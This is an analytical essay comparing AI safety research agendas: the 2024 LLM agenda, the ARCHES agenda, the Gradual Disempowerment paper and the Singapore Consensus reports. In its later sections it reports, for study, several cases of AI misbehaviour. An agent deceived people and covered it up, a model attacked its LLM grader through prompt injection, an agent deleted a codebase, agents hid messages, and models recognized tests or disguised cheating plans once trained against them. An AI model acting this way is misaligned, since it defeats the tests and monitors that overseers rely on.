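O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and other sociotechnical topics so that they could compare technical work only, which removed much of the agenda's third part. Fairness, accountability, ethics and the choice of values stayed on the list. Managing conflicts between values reached the top ten, but all 15 areas under fairness, accountability and ethics dropped out of the ranking because too few people had rated them.

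The shortage of ratings probably reflects who answered. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise and 7% named public policy or governance. The lack of ratings for fairness is therefore not evidence that it matters less than, for example, cyber abilities. The survey also cannot show whether Anwar and colleagues were right to include so much on society.

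In-context learning, the first of the agenda's 18 challenges, was missing from the ranking too. Two areas covered it, one on how it works inside a model and one on what influences it, but neither got enough ratings to be included. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105, even though the list had started from the agenda and gone through expert review.

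### Should the agenda have ranked its problems?

O'Brien and colleagues praised the agenda and similar overviews but pointed out that none ranks research directions. They argued that without a ranking, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and currently popular approaches, crowding out better work that gets less publicity.

Krueger and Anwar had raised nearly the same problem a year earlier and proposed a different remedy. They wanted researchers to spread out over many problems because it is uncertain which will prove valuable. A single ranking could work against that by drawing everyone to the top few. This argument is a good reason to give doctoral students a long list, since they also have to find a problem that suits their skills and supervisor. It is less useful to a funder with $10 million, who can't support 214 projects and has to choose among them.

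Predicting new abilities ranked first in the survey, but with so few answers, its precise rank means little. Its score was 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, and the perfect 5.00 for importance was the average of only three ratings. If one of those three people had answered 4 instead of 5, average importance would have been 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.67, and the topic would have scored 19.83 and come third. If the same person had answered 3, for "neutral", it would have scored 18.42 and come sixth.

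Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents is more secure in fourth place. It had nine ratings on each scale, and if one importance rating were a point lower, its score would fall only from 19.70 to 19.23 and it would still rank fourth. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional. A funder could reasonably use them to prefer work on agents to theories of how networks learn, but not to choose between the areas ranked first and fifth.

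Anwar and colleagues could have offered a rough ranking without a survey, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in 2021 by rating their own problems. Those ratings at least gave readers a judgement to argue with. A group of about 40 authors would have found it harder to agree, and rating 214 questions would have been tedious. But a first-year student would have benefited from some indication of which problems the authors thought most urgent or most neglected, and Krueger and Anwar were willing to give one on the forum.

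## The dispute over studying current language models rather than hypothetical future systems

### What the authors left out

Near the end of the agenda, Anwar and colleagues list what they chose not to cover. They focus on challenges that are "imminent, and relatively undisputed", and refer readers to other publications for speculative ones. They also ask other researchers to draw up similar lists of challenges for AI systems other than LLMs. The agenda also omits some older lines of safety research: agent foundations, the theory of what it means for an idealized agent to have goals and act on them; provably safe AI, which aims for systems with provable or verifiable safety; and cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other, and with people, when their interests differ.

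In practice, the agenda covers much of what this list seems to rule out, including learned optimization, long a theoretical worry. Training searches for network weights that reduce errors, and the resulting network might contain a second search process with its own objective. Anwar and colleagues discuss this as a possible explanation of in-context learning. They cite a proof that a transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) with 2L layers can simulate L steps of a standard training method on a small network. Nobody knows whether training on ordinary text produces anything like this. Researchers disagree about which algorithm a transformer learns even for fitting a straight line to data.

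The agenda also covers deception and power-seeking, with experimental evidence for both. LLM-agents sought power in text-based adventure games. An agent built on GPT-4 kept deceiving people after researchers told it that this was illegal, and then tried to cover up the deception. On collusion, Anwar and colleagues add that agents may hide messages without intending to deceive, because covert communication makes a shared task easier. They also ask how LLM-agents could cooperate better, although they list cooperative AI among the topics they omit.

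The agenda therefore excludes speculative claims more than it excludes topics. It covers power-seeking because researchers have measured it in a model, but it leaves out scenarios in which power-seeking systems take over. It discusses many of the factors that could contribute to such a takeover, but not how they might combine or how likely that is.

### The case for studying existing models

A large advantage of studying existing models is that researchers can be proved wrong. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien of the expert survey) and colleagues, who removed text about biological hazards from a model's pretraining data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to being taught that material as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The experiment is directly relevant to the agenda's question about task-blocking models, and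 other researchers can repeat it, whereas nobody can run a comparable experiment on a hypothetical system.

The other advantage of studying current models is that researchers can agree on it more easily. Anwar and colleagues complain that academics lack a consensus on AI risks and so can't "speak with one voice" to policymakers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, name three drawbacks of tying AI safety closely to human extinction. It may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that the field deals with nothing else, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. The 2024 agenda, which Kasirzadeh co-wrote, avoids these drawbacks by asking readers to accept only that LLMs have problems. The drawbacks are plausible, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence is a review of research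 papers, which can't test how people react.

In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Tegmark and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the International AI Safety Report. Early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but if people wait for clear evidence of a danger, they may be unprepared for it or too late to prevent it.

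### Starting from the worst outcomes

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, took the opposite approach, starting with human extinction and asking which research might make it less likely. They knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed extinction explicitly and at length. The 2024 agenda, which Krueger also helped write, refers readers to ARCHES, among other works, for speculative challenges.

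Critch and Krueger begin their argument for taking the subject seriously by noting that natural causes have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next period as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of past occurrences and n the number of past periods. With s = 0 and n = 100, the chance of natural extinction this century is 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. They call this calculation naive and treat the result as an upper estimate. They conclude that if humanity does go extinct within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. The calculation doesn't estimate how likely AI is to be that cause, and they don't claim that it is likely. They do argue that AI could become dangerous on this scale without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

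Critch and Krueger chose extinction over global catastrophe in general because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Anwar and colleagues give much the same reasons for avoiding speculation. To find common ground, Critch and Krueger started from an outcome to avoid, while Anwar and colleagues started from problems that are already visible.

The 29 research directions in ARCHES include familiar topics such as transparency, calibrated confidence, learning people's preferences and reliable shutdown. Critch and Krueger sort them by whether one or many people delegate work to one or many AI systems, and describe possible harmful side effects of each. A researcher could work on several of these directions with an LLM today, but under ARCHES, that researcher would also consider whether the result would still help when systems are much more powerful.

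*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues, raises a different difficulty for an agenda about LLMs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy and other central parts of society even without a sudden advance in AI or hostile systems. For example, a company may replace its staff with AI that behaves exactly as its developer intends, and competition may push other companies to do the same. Each of these systems could pass its safety tests, in which case assuring the safety of individual systems, the main aim of the 2024 agenda, would miss the danger.

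The agenda does cover jobs, inequality, corporate power and governance, each under its own heading. Kulveit and colleagues build on earlier work that also treated such areas separately, including a 2018 paper that Anton Korinek, later a co-author of the 2024 agenda, wrote with Joseph Stiglitz. They add the claim that incremental changes across these areas could amount to an existential catastrophe.

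That claim is much harder to test than a claim about a jailbreak. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two accounts of this kind, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. It is fair to question this assumption, since a society that is losing jobs or influence might slow the technology down. But Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination, so they don't regard the outcome as inevitable.

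### Social questions in every part of the work

A third group of critics objects more to how the agenda divides its problems than to its choice of systems. Anwar and colleagues largely concede this, and say they separated the social questions to make the agenda easier to navigate. They also admit that they favoured the parts of social problems that research might solve, and that their discussion of governance focuses more on the United States, Europe and China.

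The critics' best evidence is failures that better technology would not have prevented. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods, such as testing by simulated attackers and monitoring after release, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. They want researchers to study why organizations fail to apply the safeguards they have. Raji and Dobbe earlier drew a similar lesson from car crashes. A student who reads only the agenda's technical parts could design a better monitor without asking whether a company under commercial pressure would use it.

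Measurement can depend on social judgement too. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch how sycophantic its GPT-4o model had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. To test for sycophancy, engineers need some idea of where support for a user ends and flattery begins. That question is closer to the agenda's challenge on values than to its challenge on evaluation.

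Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer broader but weaker support. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, added papers by following citations, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers on AI safety. They found a wide range of practical work and argue that AI safety naturally extends older engineering practice in fields such as aviation and medicine. They also think the usual split between near-term and long-term problems is too simple, because ideas like corrigibility (the degree to which a system lets people correct it or shut it down) matter to both.

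Most of the 383 papers dealt with less dramatic risks, and the largest group concerned noisy data and outliers. The search may explain some of this, since "robust" was one of its three safety terms and the databases leave out online forums and many preprints. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, terms about people, trust and society formed one cluster, and three kinds of technical work formed the others. This shows that the field is broad, but suggests that many researchers separate social and technical questions much as the agenda does.

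Merging the two would make the agenda harder for its intended readers to use. If every challenge included law, economics and company management, a first-year student who wanted to work on backdoors would have much more to read and might find fewer questions to start on alone.

### What the Singapore reports added

The two *Singapore Consensus* reports show what happened to the excluded topics when a larger group drew up a list.

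| Topic | 2024 agenda | 2025 consensus | 2026 consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | LLMs and LLM-agents | General-purpose AI, including systems that handle images or robotic actions | Same as 2025 |
| Loss of control | Ingredients such as deception and power-seeking | A section | A section, with gradual disempowerment added |
| Models that recognize tests | Awareness of monitoring, under LLM-agents | A remark under agent foundations | A priority for evaluation |
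| Societal resilience | No heading | One paragraph | One of four main parts |
| Agent foundations | Excluded | A topic under control | No heading |
| Provable safety | Excluded | A section | Part of verification |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Excluded, but in some questions | A brief mention | A section |

Both reports define loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues reported that expert opinion on the chance of this happening within several years ranged widely, from implausible to likely, but they still included the risk. The agenda's word "undisputed" is therefore ambiguous, because people can agree that a risk deserves research while disagreeing about how probable it is. Anwar and colleagues could have included more of these risks without asking anyone to accept a forecast. Agreement that a risk deserves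 research has limits, though, and Casper and Mindermann concede that not all their contributors agreed on how to prioritize the research.

Loss of control has also become a less speculative subject. Researchers now test models for abilities it might require, such as copying themselves to other computers or resisting shutdown. Casper and Mindermann say these tests show parts of the problem, and that no current system could cause a full loss of control. They still describe assessing this risk as more prediction than empirical science. The agenda anticipated such tests when it called for benchmarks of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

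The Anwar et al. agenda only partly anticipated work on societal resilience. It called for developers or regulators to monitor systems after release and to have action plans for new kinds of failure. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann devoted a separate part of their work to resilience because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Their proposals include faster repair of software flaws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared incident reporting. Much of this work protects people from dangerous models whether or not anyone can provide assurance about those models, so it fits poorly in an agenda built around assurance.

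Two of the excluded topics became less prominent between the 2025 and 2026 reports. Agent foundations had a place in the 2025 report but no heading in 2026, and guaranteed safety went from having its own section to being part of a section on verification. Casper and Mindermann say that such guarantees aren't currently practical for the most advanced systems. Anwar et al. lost little by leaving these two topics out.

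### Whether the work carries over

Much of the dispute is about whether safety work on present models will still be useful for stronger ones. If it will, people who fear extinction have good reason to study LLMs. Otherwise, the work could do harm. Critch and Krueger warned that techniques that work today but fail on more powerful systems "could yield a false sense of security". They saw the question of which techniques will generalize as an important source of research problems.

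Some results should last because they concern a type of network rather than a particular model. Anwar and colleagues report that a transformer working in a single pass can't solve some fairly simple problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. If it can write out a number of intermediate steps that grows polynomially with the length of the problem, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results also hold for larger transformers, but they describe what a network could compute, which may be more than training will teach it, and a new type of network would need a new proof.

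Other work has been slow to transfer to LLM-agents. Before these agents existed, researchers had developed ways for reinforcement-learning agents to cooperate, such as contracts and reputations. Anwar and colleagues doubted that these methods would transfer easily, because LLM-agents have no explicit objective, are far larger, and pick up human biases from their training text. Early experiments were encouraging. Two years later, Casper and Mindermann wrote that developers had not yet applied these techniques to the most advanced systems.

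According to Casper and Mindermann, a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it works as an agent than when it works as a chatbot, so its safety training can fail to carry over. This supports the decision to include LLM-agents in the agenda in 2024, when most LLMs were still in search and chat products. An incident in July 2025, when an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, also supports it. The agenda had warned about actions like this, which cause damage that the user never thought to rule out. By 2026, some projects had agents earning cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, which might well have been called speculative two years earlier.

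The most serious evidence against easy transfer from current models to future ones is that models can recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Ordinary tests rely on the model behaving the same way in real use, and a model that can tell the difference may not. Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognize a well-designed test.

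The 2024 agenda came close to the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model had learned about prompt injection from explanatory text. When given a task and told that another LLM would score its answer, the model attacked the scorer instead. But they discuss this under the monitoring of agents. Their challenge on evaluation concentrates on prompt wording, leaked test items and biased judges, which can spoil a test even if the model doesn't know it is being tested. The focus on undisputed problems had a drawback here, because the agenda had placed the leading threat to assurance two years later outside evaluation.

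Monitoring has a similar weakness. Tegmark and colleagues describe a model that wrote out plans to cheat on programming tasks. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. A method that reads a model's reasoning may therefore stop working once developers use it as a training signal. Findings like these came from existing models, which supports the agenda's approach. They also suggest that researchers can study transfer by applying the same safeguard to successive models and seeing when it stops working.

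The speed of AI development is also a problem for the agenda's format. Casper and Mindermann report that developers now use their own models across their organizations, including to build new models and automate safety evaluation. By the time a doctoral student has answered one of the agenda's thesis-sized questions, the model under study may be obsolete, or AI agents may have already run the experiments. Questions with a clear measure of success, such as how much poisoned text an attack needs, seem easiest to hand over to agents. It is harder to hand over the question of whether an AI system that oversees other systems is aligned, which Casper and Mindermann say nobody has yet been able to verify.
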